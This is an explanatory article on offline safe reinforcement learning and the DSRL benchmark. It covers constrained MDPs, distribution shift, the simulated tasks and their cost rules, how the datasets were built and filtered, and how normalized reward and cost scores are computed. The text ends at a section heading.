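# Measuring reward and safety cost of offline reinforcement learning agents in simulation

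## Offline learning, safety costs and the role of the simulator

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, on a fixed set of recorded experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, adjusts its behavior and acts again, often millions of times. Offline training is most appealing in fields such as driving and medicine, where a half-trained agent could hurt someone. For these fields, researchers also measure a safety cost, a number that grows whenever the agent does something forbidden. They train the agent on the records, run it in a simulator, and publish the total reward and safety cost it collected there.

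### Reward and cost on a simulated road

In a driving simulator, an agent might control a car on a road with a forbidden zone along one edge. At each short time step, the agent receives a *state* (the car's position, its speed and the distance to nearby obstacles) and picks an *action* (a steering angle and a throttle setting). It picks according to a *policy*, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. An *episode* is one complete drive, from the start line until the car arrives or time runs out.

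At each step, the car also earns a reward of 1 for every meter of progress and incurs a cost of 1 if it is inside the forbidden zone, or 0 if it is not. The sum of the rewards over one episode is the *reward return* R, and the sum of the costs is the *cost return* C. A car that covers 250 meters and spends 12 steps in the zone finishes with R = 250 and C = 12. The cost depends only on whether the car is in the zone, so a step there at walking pace adds as much as a step at full speed.

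*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues against subtracting the safety cost from the reward to get a single score. The designer would have to fix the penalty per unit of cost in advance, with no way to calculate which penalty produces a desired level of safety. Suppose a shortcut through the zone gains the car 60 meters, at one point per meter, and takes 12 forbidden steps. The car scores higher by taking the shortcut if the penalty is below 5 points per step, and by going round if it is above 5. In a realistic task, the designer can find that threshold only by training agents and watching them. Too light a penalty produces a dangerous agent, and too heavy a one may produce an agent that learns nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the alternative with a car that earns money per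 trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer first chooses an acceptable collision rate, then adjusts the fine during training until the car meets it.

### The constrained problem

The formal version of that idea is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a separate cost function. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the benchmark DSRL, write the task as follows, with τ for the trajectory of one episode:

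$$\text{choose }\pi\text{ to maximize }\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]\ \text{ while keeping }\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward return among those whose expected cost return is at most κ. A person chooses κ, the cost limit, which other papers call the threshold or budget. Once a policy is under the limit, reducing its cost further does not improve its ranking. Ray and colleagues regard this as a virtue, since safety requirements generally have a point beyond which more caution no longer makes a system usefully safer. The mathematics does not determine whether ten steps in the forbidden zone is such a point for a real car, so that has to be judged separately.

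The constraint applies to the expected cost return, so single episodes can exceed the limit κ. If κ is 10, a policy that stays out of the zone on nine drives in ten and spends 100 steps inside it on the tenth has an expected cost return of exactly 10 and satisfies the constraint. A policy that spends 11 steps in the zone on every drive violates it. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint; a hard constraint would forbid any violation at any step. Ray and colleagues list some intermediate options, which include capping the probability that the cost return exceeds a given level, capping the average cost return of the worst share of episodes (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR), and setting a separate limit for each state. Most offline methods use the plain expectation, as does DSRL.

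Xu and colleagues discount the sum of costs. They multiply a cost t steps into the episode by γ^t, with γ below 1, so a late violation weighs less than an early one. Liu and colleagues add up the costs without discounting. A limit of 10 therefore means different things under the two conventions, and anyone who trains with one and tests with the other has to convert the limit.

### Why train on recordings

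An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try dangerous actions. OpenAI's example is a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training and could hit people nearby. A barrier around the arm would protect them, but barriers can't solve the problem for a car on a public road or for the treatment of a patient. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat someone, and that a partly trained one is out of the question. But hospitals already hold treatment histories, and the physicians' decisions in them can serve as the actions in training data.

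The offline learner receives a fixed dataset. Each entry holds a state, the action taken there, the next state, the reward and the cost. The policy that produced the entries, called the *behavior policy*, may be a human driver, an old controller or a mixture of several, and the learner often has no information about which. Training on the dataset causes no new accidents, but the dataset may contain past ones (Xu and colleagues mention high-speed collisions). These are useful because a learner trained only on safe driving has little data for estimating the cost of unsafe driving.

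### Actions the data do not contain

Offline learning is difficult because a policy that improves on the recorded behavior has to act differently from it. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the driver had braked later. Standard machine learning assumes that the cases a model meets in use resemble those in its training data, but a policy learned offline is meant to depart from that data. The resulting mismatch is called *distribution shift*, and it causes problems in two ways.

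One concerns actions. Many methods train a critic, a neural network that estimates the Q-value: the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there on. For a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, the learning rule moves the estimate toward

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where a′ is the action that the *new* policy would take in s′. If every recorded driver braked before a certain bend, and the new policy favors full throttle there, then Q(s′, a′) is a guess about something absent from the data, and the rule copies that guess into the estimates for earlier states. Policy training makes this worse, because it searches for actions with high estimated value and so tends to pick out the guesses that err upward. In online learning the car would try the throttle, leave the road, and the estimate would fall. Offline, nothing corrects it. Fujimoto,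 Meger and Precup named the problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). A follow-up comparison, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that on data from a single behavior policy even algorithms designed for offline use failed to outperform that policy.

A *cost critic*, which estimates future cost in the same way, has the same weakness. According to Liu and colleagues, small biases in a Q-value rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning, but they do matter under a cost limit. Underestimating the cost nearly removes the penalty, so the policy drives recklessly, while overestimating it makes the policy overly cautious, so it collects little reward.

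The other kind of damage concerns states and occurs even without a critic. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case result for an agent that simply copies the recorded actions. Suppose the data include the best action for every recorded state, and the agent errs with probability ε per step on states like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes is of order H²ε. If the agent could also collect data on the states it reaches itself, with the best action for each, the bound would fall to order Hε. For H = 300 and ε = 0.001, that is 90 mistakes against 0.3. The first bound is larger because one mistake can carry the car into a state no recorded driver has been in, where the small error rate no longer applies and the agent may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

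Xu and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, keeping the new policy close to the recorded behavior, can conflict with a cost limit. If half the recorded drivers cut through the forbidden zone, a policy that matches the records cuts through it too, so staying close to them can mean exceeding κ. Throwing out the unsafe drives removes the conflict, but also most of the fast driving. A better solution would combine the fast driver's handling of the straight with the careful driver's line past the zone. Researchers call this *stitching*, and it needs the kind of value estimates that distribution shift makes unreliable.

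### Training without the simulator, testing with it

In nearly all published work, researchers use a simulator to evaluate the finished policy. They train on the dataset without any contact with the simulator, then run the trained policy in it for a number of episodes and record the reward return and cost return of each. A simulated crash harms nobody, so they can count violations directly.

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, gave this arrangement its standard form. Each of their tasks has a dataset for training, typically of a million steps, and a simulator for evaluation. They describe the simulator as a compromise. A new policy takes actions that the dataset lacks, so its score cannot be read directly from the data. Running the policy on a real system would measure its performance, but few other laboratories could repeat the test. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's returns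 from data recorded under other policies, but Fu and colleagues judged it not yet reliable enough. They cite a 2017 contest in advertisement placement that used a dataset of unprecedented size from the company Criteo. The estimates still varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

Anyone who has the simulator could train an agent in it and let the agent try actions that the records lack. The exercise bans this interaction because the simulator stands in for a real road on which nobody may experiment. Levine and colleagues take the popularity of training in simulation, with later transfer to real machines, as a sign of how weak offline methods are, since good ones would often make the hand-built simulator unnecessary. Researchers developing those methods still need simulators for testing. They can also easily bend the ban on interaction by using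 the same simulator to choose a method's settings before the official test. Liu and colleagues did this openly to find out the most that each algorithm could do, though Fu and colleagues had warned that the practice leads to over-optimistic expectations.

### From Safety Gym to DSRL

CMDPs date back to the mathematician Eitan Altman's work in the 1990s. The current way of reporting scores dates from November 2019, when Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost signals, 18 of them with constraints. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism and ranked every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. They reported the average reward return, the average cost return and, because their agents learned online, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps.

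D4RL, released in April 2020, provided common datasets for offline learning but did not include safety costs. *Minari* (2026), a public hub for reinforcement learning data, still hosts 31 of them among its 338 datasets and lists no collection devoted to safety.

DSRL combined the two lines of work. The first version, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), kept D4RL's data interface, added an entry for costs, and covered 38 tasks from three families of simulated environments. The journal version followed in July 2024. DSRL compares agents on two of Safety Gym's three quantities, the reward return and the cost return. It omits the third, the safety cost incurred during training, because an offline agent takes no steps in the environment while it trains.

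### The methods in the result tables

Two of the method abbreviations in tables of DSRL results end in "Lag", for Lagrange multiplier, which is the adjustable fine from OpenAI's example. These methods maximize estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, raising λ while the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Offline, the cost estimate comes from a cost critic, which has the weakness described above.

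- BC-All is behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded action in each state. It uses all the data, safe and unsafe.
- BC-Safe does the same with only those recorded episodes whose cost return satisfies the limit.
- BCQ-Lag learns a model that generates actions like the recorded ones, allows only small changes to them, and applies the multiplier to the result.
- BEAR-Lag applies the same multiplier but keeps the policy near the data with a penalty on the statistical distance between its actions and the recorded ones.
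- CPQ, the method of Xu and colleagues, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It pushes their estimated cost above the limit. The reward critic then counts the future reward as zero wherever the next action's estimated cost exceeds the limit.
- COptiDICE works by distribution correction: it assigns weights to the recorded state-action pairs so that the weighted data resemble what a better policy within the limit would encounter, and derives the policy from those weights.
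- CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, is a sequence model that predicts the next action from the preceding steps together with a target reward and a target cost. The user sets both targets at test time. Liu and colleagues had to retrain every other method in their comparison for each new limit.
- FISOR belongs to the reachability methods, which come from control theory and aim at a hard constraint. It estimates from the data the states from which a policy can still avoid all violations, seeks reward inside that region, and outside it tries only to reduce the danger.

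## The simulated tasks, their cost signals and their datasets

DSRL takes its 38 tasks from three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, contributes 21 tasks in which simulated robots navigate or run. Bullet-Safety-Gym contributes eight similar tasks with shorter episodes, and MetaDrive contributes nine in which a car drives through traffic. Each simulator has its own rules for reward and cost. Researchers still use the benchmark regularly. For example, *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new method on 17 of the tasks.

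| Simulator | Tasks | Maximum episode length (steps) | Cost limits κ | Recorded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 500 (Circle) or 1,000 (all others) | 20, 40, 80 | 51,709 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 100 to 500 | 10, 20, 40 | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 1,000 | 10, 20, 40 | 9,000 |

Liu and colleagues test every method at all three limits set for each simulator. The limits don't change with episode length, so the same limit can be strict in one task and lax in another. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 40 allows violations in 4 percent of the steps of a full-length MetaDrive episode, but in 40 percent of the steps of a BallRun episode, which lasts 100 steps. In CarRun, the highest cost return in the dataset is 40, so every recorded episode of that task satisfies the loosest limit.

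### A robot among hazards

Sixteen of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks combine a job (Goal, Button, Push or Circle) with one of two wheeled robots and one of two difficulty levels. In Goal, the robot has to reach a marked spot. In Button, it has to touch a highlighted button, and in Push, it has to move a box to a marked spot. The other five tasks, called Velocity, reward jointed robots for moving forward but set a speed limit.

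The documentation page Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* gives the reward at each step as

$$r_t=(D_{\text{last}}-D_{\text{now}})\,\beta$$

where D is the distance to the goal before and after the step, and β is a scale factor. The robot also receives a fixed bonus each time it reaches the goal, which then jumps to a new random place. The episode ends after 1,000 steps. Because the robot loses reward when it moves away and regains it when it comes back, the route to a given goal doesn't affect the distance reward. A robot that starts 2 units away earns about 2β whether it drives straight or goes round an obstacle. What a detour does cost is time, so a cautious robot reaches fewer goals before the episode runs out.

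Level 1 has eight hazards, which are zones where the robot incurs a cost if it enters, and one vase, which it can knock without incurring a cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and the robot also incurs a cost when it touches a vase or sets one in motion.

The page names the hazards as a source of cost without giving the amount per step, and researchers have used more than one rule. In the Goal task of *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022), the cost is a magnitude, the depth of the robot inside the hazard:

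$$c=\max(0,\ R^h-d^h)$$

Here R^h is the radius of the hazard and d^h is the robot's distance from its center. With a radius of 0.3, a robot 0.05 inside the edge incurs a cost of 0.05, and one at the center incurs 0.3. Under a 0/1 flag, both would incur 1. A cost return of 20 would mean 20 steps inside the hazard under the flag, but at least 67 under the depth rule. Costs that two papers report on "Goal" are therefore not comparable if one paper uses the flag and the other uses the depth rule.

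The cost in the Velocity tasks is similarly ambiguous. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the simulator, gives the cost as the robot's speed, √(v_x² + v_y²), so any movement would incur a cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a cost that arises only above a speed threshold. The published scores are consistent with the threshold version. On the task with the robot HalfCheetah, COptiDICE reached 65 percent of the way up the reward scale with a cost of 0.00, which would be impossible if every forward step incurred a cost.

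### A circle wider than the safe zone

Sven Gronauer released Bullet-Safety-Gym in 2022. Its agents are a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", and each performs two tasks. In Run, the agent receives reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for leaving a corridor or going too fast.

In Circle, according to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the reward increases with the agent's speed and with its closeness to the line of a large circle. The agent pays a cost when it leaves a safety zone that lies between two boundaries. The circle is wider than the zone, so an agent that follows it all the way round has to leave the zone on every lap. The cost is a 0/1 flag:

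$$c=\mathbf{1}[x>x_{\text{lim}}]$$

The boundary, x_lim, is smaller than the radius of the circle. The cost is 1 whenever the agent's x coordinate lies beyond x_lim, no matter how far. An episode lasts at most 200 steps for the ball, 300 for the car and the drone, and 500 for the ant.

### A car in traffic

The nine MetaDrive tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with three densities of traffic. The simulator's documentation page, *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, describes a reward with three parts. The car earns 1 point per unit of distance along its lane, plus up to 0.1 points per step in proportion to its speed, with the maximum at 80 km/h. It receives 10 points on arrival. If it leaves the road or crashes, it loses 5 points, and that penalty replaces the reward for the step. With the default settings, an accident therefore lowers the reward as well as raising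 the cost, even though the separate cost signal was meant to keep the two apart.

The default cost is 1 for each step in which the car hits a vehicle or object or leaves the road, even if more than one of these happens in the same step. An episode ends when the car reaches its destination, leaves the road or reaches the step limit. In the ordinary version of the simulator, a collision also ends the episode. The version for safety research lets the car continue, because frequent early endings would make the task too hard to learn. In that version, a car that stays in contact with another for 12 steps therefore receives a cost of 12, while a car that leaves the road receives a cost of only 1 for doing so.

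DSRL's rules differ from these. The software page directs users to a separate copy of MetaDrive's code, and Liu and colleagues list speeding as a third source of cost, which the official defaults omit. Later papers differ on whether speeding counts. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes it among the safety criteria, while *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions only collisions and off-road driving. This affects how to read the score tables, since a cost return of 20 could mean 20 steps of colliding with cars or 20 steps slightly over the speed limit.

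DSRL also sets higher cost limits for the driving tasks than the simulator's own paper, *MetaDrive* (2021), which tested online safe-learning methods with a limit of 1. DSRL's strictest limit is 10.

CPQ averaged a normalized cost of 0.06 over the nine driving tasks, with a reward slightly below the lowest in the recorded data. Liu and colleagues describe this as almost zero cost with low reward and don't report how the episodes ended. The rule about leaving the road may explain the result. If their copy of MetaDrive keeps the official rule, a car that swerved off the road at once would get roughly these scores. Its cost return would be 1 and couldn't rise further, because the episode would be over. Dividing 1 by each of the limits 10, 20 and 40 and averaging gives a normalized cost of 0.058, far below the permitted maximum of 1, while a parked car that nobody hit would have a cost of 0.

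### The same circle in two simulators

Safety-Gymnasium also has a Circle task, and Liu and colleagues call its definition almost identical to the one in Bullet-Safety-Gym. But they found that many methods that stay within the cost limit in Bullet-Safety-Gym exceed it in Safety-Gymnasium. The contrast is clearest for the car. The table gives the normalized cost averaged over the three limits, where a value above 1 exceeds the limit.

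| Method | Safety-Gymnasium, level 1 (500 steps) | Safety-Gymnasium, level 2 (500 steps) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (300 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 4.39 | 6.44 | 3.74 |
| BC-Safe | 1.38 | 3.38 | 0.84 |
| CDT | 1.73 | 2.53 | 0.95 |
| BCQ-Lag | 5.25 | 6.58 | 1.89 |
| BEAR-Lag | 5.46 | 6.82 | 2.18 |
| CPQ | 2.29 | 2.69 | 0.33 |
| COptiDICE | 5.72 | 7.99 | 3.14 |

Three of the seven methods are benchmark-safe in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and none is in Safety-Gymnasium. Stricter limits can't explain the difference, because Safety-Gymnasium's limits of 20, 40 and 80 allow violations on 4 to 16 percent of 500 steps, and the limits for the Bullet-Safety-Gym car allow them on 3 to 13 percent of 300 steps.

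Liu and colleagues suggest the cause is that Safety-Gymnasium's episodes have more steps and each step covers less simulated time. Both differences could plausibly matter. The worst-case bound for an agent that copies recorded actions grows with the square of the number of steps, so going from 300 steps to 500 multiplies it by 2.8, while the limits only double. Step length matters because the cost counts steps rather than seconds. If one simulator computes 50 steps per second and another computes 10, one second over the line adds 50 to the cost in the first and 10 in the second.

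But Liu and colleagues did not test the explanation by varying only the episode length or step length, and their other results give it mixed support. Within Bullet-Safety-Gym, CDT has a normalized cost of about 1 with the ball, the car and the drone, whose episodes are short, and 1.78 with the ant, whose episodes last 500 steps. This fits the explanation, but the ant is also harder to control, because the agent must choose eight numbers at each step, compared with two for the car. The results for Point, the simpler robot in Safety-Gymnasium, fit less well. Its level 1 Circle episodes also last 500 steps, yet BC-Safe, CDT and CPQ all stay within the cost limit, with normalized costs of 0.16, 0.69 and 0.75.

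The car tasks also differ in the size of the car's state, which consists of 40 numbers in Safety-Gymnasium and 8 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. The recorded data reach cost returns of 250 and 400 at Safety-Gymnasium's two levels, but only 100 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, so an agent that copies everything has much less safe examples to copy in Safety-Gymnasium. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap. The comparison shows that a method's safety score depends heavily on details that aren't apparent from the task's name.

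### How the recordings were made

The recorded experience in DSRL comes from agents that learned online in the simulators by trial and error. Liu and colleagues trained them with seven safe-learning algorithms, which they call experts, most of which use a Lagrange multiplier. During training, the researchers gradually raised or lowered the cost limit so that one run could produce reckless, moderate and timid behaviour. They also kept the experts' choice of actions fairly random throughout, because an agent that settles early on one way of driving would adapt poorly when the limit changed, and its recordings would vary little.

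The researchers then pooled the episodes from all the algorithms and limits and thinned the pool with a density filter. They plotted each episode by its total cost and total reward, and the filter removed some episodes only from crowded regions of the plot. The resulting datasets contain more than 75,000 episodes in total, with 651 for CarRun at the low end and 5,728 for the Bullet-Safety-Gym ant on Circle at the high end.

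The filter changes how often each kind of behavior appears in the dataset. Suppose the pool for a task holds 900 episodes with a cost near 20 and 30 with a cost near 80. A filter that keeps at most 30 episodes in each region leaves the two groups equal in size. The share of dangerous episodes in the dataset then depends on the filter and is a poor measure of how often the experts behaved dangerously. This matters most for BC-All, which copies dangerous episodes in proportion to their share of the dataset.

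Two episodes can also have the same total reward and cost even though the agent behaved differently. For example, one car might go around a hazard to the left and another to the right. The filter counts such episodes as near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues concede that some of the discarded episodes may not have been redundant, but argue that the remaining ones are diverse enough for the tasks.

For the MetaDrive driving tasks, the researchers collected data by controlling the car with the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule from traffic research, and varied its settings to make the driving more or less aggressive. Each of the nine tasks has exactly 1,000 episodes collected this way. The common description of DSRL as data from trained safe-learning experts therefore applies only to the other 29 of its 38 tasks.

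### The cost-reward plot

Liu and colleagues show what a dataset contains by plotting each episode, or trajectory, as a point, with its cost return on the horizontal axis and its reward return on the vertical axis. Widely spread points mean that the dataset includes many combinations of reward and cost, while a tight cluster means that the agents behaved much alike. The recorded reward returns also set the top and bottom of the scale for normalized reward.

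The upper edge of the cloud, called the reward frontier, shows the highest reward recorded at each level of cost. In the Bullet-Safety-Gym and Velocity tasks, it rises with cost, so the episodes with the most reward also have high cost. These tasks have little randomness, and an agent usually has to take more risk to get more reward, for example by following the circle outside the safe zone. The frontier also rises in most of the MetaDrive plots.

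In Goal, Button and Push, the slope largely disappears because the floor layout is random. Sometimes the goal lies straight ahead with no hazard in between, and the robot collects a high reward at no cost. A point in the upper left corner of the plot may therefore come from an easy layout, and a policy that copied that episode could do much worse on the next one. Liu and colleagues report that the trade-off reappears in the experts' training curves, which average several episodes per policy and so reduce the effect of lucky layouts.

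Liu and colleagues use the word *tempting* for trajectories with high reward and high cost, which lie in the upper right of the plot. A learner is drawn to the actions in them because their estimated reward is high. To reject them, it has to rely on its estimate of cost, which distribution shift makes unreliable. In Circle, the tempting trajectories are fast laps that cross the boundary, though the stretches inside the zone are still useful for stitching.

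### Thinning, cutting and falsifying the data

DSRL includes three filters that alter a dataset before training. Researchers can use them to test how a method performs on worse data without collecting new data. Liu and colleagues ran all three on the Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reported averages for each simulator, so the results for a single task could be quite different from the curves they show.

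The first filter reduces the number of trajectories. Most methods incurred more cost as the data became sparser. The safety of BCQ-Lag and CPQ depended noticeably on the amount of data, while CDT changed little. Their cost critics may explain this sensitivity, since with fewer trajectories a critic has to estimate the cost of more actions that the data doesn't cover. But that can't be the full explanation, because BEAR-Lag also has a cost critic, and Liu and colleagues don't single it out as sensitive to the amount of data.

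The second filter deletes a chosen rectangle of the cost-reward plot. Liu and colleagues used it in two ways:

- For the *tempting* dataset, they took the lower half of the cost range and removed the trajectories with the higher rewards. The learner then sees safe episodes that earn little and dangerous ones that earn a lot, and has no example of an episode that is both safe and well rewarded.
- For the *low-reward* dataset, they made the same cut in the upper half of the cost range. The dangerous episodes that remain earn little, so the learner has no reason to imitate them.

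In the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, training on the tempting dataset usually led to policies with high reward and high cost, while training on the low-reward dataset tended to reduce cost. The same method can appear safe or unsafe depending on which episodes were filtered out, even though the task, the cost rule and the limit stay the same. For an organization using its own records, how the episodes are distributed across reward and cost may matter as much as the choice of method.

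The third filter falsifies labels by selecting 1, 5 or 10 percent of the high-cost trajectories, lowering their recorded cost returns below the limit and raising their reward returns. Liu and colleagues call these "lucky" trajectories and compare them to real episodes in which a bad policy happens to get a good result. Several methods performed much worse with this filter. The clearest case was CPQ on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where the reward fell substantially and the cost rose. The main text of the 2023 preprint contains a faulty plot of this experiment, corrected in the appendix, but the finding about CPQ is the same in both.

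The comparison with luck is a little misleading. When a reckless driver gets home without an accident, the record of the drive is correct. The filter takes a drive that went through the forbidden zone and records that it mostly did not, which is more like a broken sensor or a careless labeler. This is still a realistic problem, and it is especially serious for BC-Safe, which would accept the falsified episode as safe.

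### How closely the data resemble real logs

An actual operator's records would differ from these datasets in several respects, and most of the differences make DSRL the easier place to learn.

DSRL's datasets differ from real logs in coverage. A bus company's drivers have broadly similar training and try to avoid accidents, so their trips would form a dense cluster at low cost with a few scattered points at higher cost. DSRL's data instead comes from agents trained under many cost limits, with episodes then removed from the dense regions. This suits a benchmark that tests each method at three limits, because it needs examples on both sides of all three. But it also gives a learner plenty of evidence about the cost of dangerous behavior, which a careful operator's logs would lack. DSRL's mixtures of many policies also don't test whether a method can improve on a single behavior policy, which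 offline algorithms had failed to do in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

The recorded experts were also trained to maximize the same reward, under the same cost rule, that the benchmark later uses to evaluate the learner. Human drivers have other aims, such as comfort and punctuality, and aren't given explicit weights for them. The Intelligent Driver Model is somewhat closer to a human in this respect, since it follows the traffic and doesn't learn from the reward. But it is still a formula, and increasing its aggressiveness may not reproduce the causes of dangerous human driving, which could include fatigue or phone use.

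DSRL labels every recorded step with a cost, which the simulator can calculate without error because it has the position of every object. A real log might contain positions and speeds, but someone would have to decide afterwards what counted as unsafe and search the log for it. Near misses that left no trace would get a cost of 0. The filter that falsifies labels gives some idea of how much damage wrong labels do, but it alters whole trajectories at random, whereas real labeling errors would probably cluster in situations where sensors are least reliable.

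The filter that deletes regions can make the datasets more realistic, and Liu and colleagues designed it partly to imitate operators who are too cautious or too bold. A researcher could imitate a careful operator's log fairly well by deleting almost everything above the cost limit, but their two published cuts leave many dangerous trajectories in place. They acknowledge that methods may overfit to the three simulators and say they would like the field to move to real data.

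## How the two scores are computed

In DSRL's main result table, BC-Safe has a reward of 0.50 and a cost of 0.84 on the Bullet-Safety-Gym task CarCircle. These scores summarize 180 simulated episodes, in which nine trained policies drove under three different cost limits. Later papers use the same two formulas, but some change the limits, the set of tasks or both, so policies with equal scores in two papers can behave quite differently.

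### From 180 episodes to one table entry

Liu and colleagues produce each entry in the table as follows:

1. They choose a cost limit κ. For Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive it is 10, 20 or 40, and for Safety-Gymnasium it is 20, 40 or 80.
2. They train a policy for that limit on the task's dataset, with the random seed set to 0. Training takes 100,000 or 200,000 updates of the network, depending on the simulator.
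3. They run the policy in the simulator for 20 episodes and add up the rewards and costs of each one, without discounting.
4. They convert the reward return and the cost return to normalized scores.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the seeds 10 and 20, and then do everything again for the other two limits.
6. They average all the normalized rewards into one number and all the normalized costs into another.

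Most methods use the limit κ, either during training or, in CDT's case, at test time. BC-All never uses it, so it behaves the same whatever the limit is, which makes it useful for checking the arithmetic later.

Earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning usually tested agents at a single safety cost limit. Liu and colleagues used three, to see whether a method could adapt to both strict and loose limits. They stopped at three because a fine grid of limits would have required training thousands of policies.

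Both scores are computed from the policy as it stands at the end of training, even if an earlier version did better. Whether a policy stays within the cost limit can therefore depend on when training stops. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* plots the cost of two versions of its reachability method, FOCAL, during training. On both tasks plotted, one version exceeded the limit at several points and was back under it at others.

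Each score in DSRL's journal table also has a ± figure. According to the caption, this is the standard deviation over the 180 episodes, but that can't be right for BC-All, whose cost on Safety-Gymnasium's CarCircle1 is 4.39 ± 0.10. BC-All ignores κ, so its cost return is about the same at every limit, here about 150. Dividing 150 by the limits of 20, 40 and 80 gives 7.5, 3.8 and 1.9, and those three values alone have a standard deviation of 2.3. The 0.10 would fit a spread between seeds, taken after averaging over the limits, though Liu and colleagues don't describe such a calculation.

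### Normalizing the reward

Rewards have no natural unit and no natural zero. A task's designer could pay 1 point per meter or 100, or hand out 500 free points at the start of every episode, and the best policy would stay the same. Raw returns from two tasks therefore can't go into one average. Liu and colleagues instead compute where a policy's return lies between the lowest and the highest return on record for the task M:

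$$R_{\text{normalized}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}(M)}{r_{\max}(M)-r_{\min}(M)}$$

Here R_π is the policy's reward return. If the recorded returns for a task run from 100 to 500, a policy that collects 300 scores 0.5 and one that collects 200 scores 0.25. The first policy earned one and a half times as much reward as the second but has twice the score, because the formula subtracts the lowest recorded return from each policy's return. Normalized rewards on the same task can therefore be meaningfully compared by their differences but not by their ratios.

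The ends of the reward scale are the worst and best returns among the recorded episodes, so a policy can score outside it. BCQ-Lag scores 1.05 on HalfCheetahVelocity, so it collected more reward than any recorded episode. CPQ and BEAR-Lag both score −1.01 on AntVelocity, which puts their returns below the worst recorded one by about the full width of the scale. That result lowers BEAR-Lag's average reward on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks from 0.46 to 0.39. Both methods have a cost of 0.00 on AntVelocity and count as safe.

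A safe policy may also be unable to reach the top of the scale. In many DSRL tasks, the highest recorded rewards come from episodes with high cost, and r_max is computed without regard to cost. A normalized reward of 0.6 on such a task could be mediocre or close to the best that any policy within the cost limit can achieve. Readers can't tell which, because the table doesn't include the best achievable reward for each limit.

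Liu and colleagues fix r_min and r_max once for each task, because their data filters would otherwise shift the scale. If a filter removed every episode with a return above 400 from the example dataset, a policy that collects 300 would still score 0.5 with the fixed constants, but it would score 0.67 if r_max were the highest remaining return. The FOCAL paper defines r_min and r_max as the lowest and highest returns in the dataset. The two definitions may well give the same numbers for a complete dataset, but they generally won't for a filtered one.

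A normalized reward of 50 in one paper can be the same score as 0.50 in another. The formula in the 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues multiplies the normalized reward by 100, although the preprint's tables use a scale of 0 to 1. The journal version drops the factor of 100.

### Normalizing the cost

Cost does have a natural zero, since a return of 0 means that the agent did nothing the task forbids. It also has a natural yardstick in the limit. The formula for the normalized cost is

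$$C_{\text{normalized}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}$$

where C_π is the policy's cost return. The small positive number ε prevents division by zero when κ is 0. For every other limit the journal version sets ε to 0, which leaves C_π/κ. A car that spends 12 steps in the forbidden zone under a limit of 10 scores 1.2, and it is 20 percent over the limit.

The only stated reason for treating cost differently from reward is that it distinguishes the results better. Dividing by κ also has the practical advantage of putting the pass mark at 1 for every task and limit. If cost were instead scaled from zero to the highest recorded cost return, readers would have to look up a different pass mark for each task and limit. The strictest limit would lie at 0.125 for BallRun (10 out of a maximum of 80) and at 0.067 for CarButton2 (20 out of 300). Dividing by κ also preserves ratios, so a score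 of 2 means twice the permitted cost.

When the cost limit is zero, the size of the normalized cost depends on the arbitrary choice of ε. A policy with no violations scores ε/ε, which is 1. A single unsafe step raises the score to 2 if ε = 1 and to 11 if ε = 0.1, so only the comparison with 1 is informative. The journal table's caption calls a policy safe if its normalized cost is smaller than 1, which would exclude a policy with no violations under a zero limit. This does not affect DSRL's tables, because none of its limits is zero. The FOCAL paper counts a score of exactly 1 as safe.

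### Averaging over the limits

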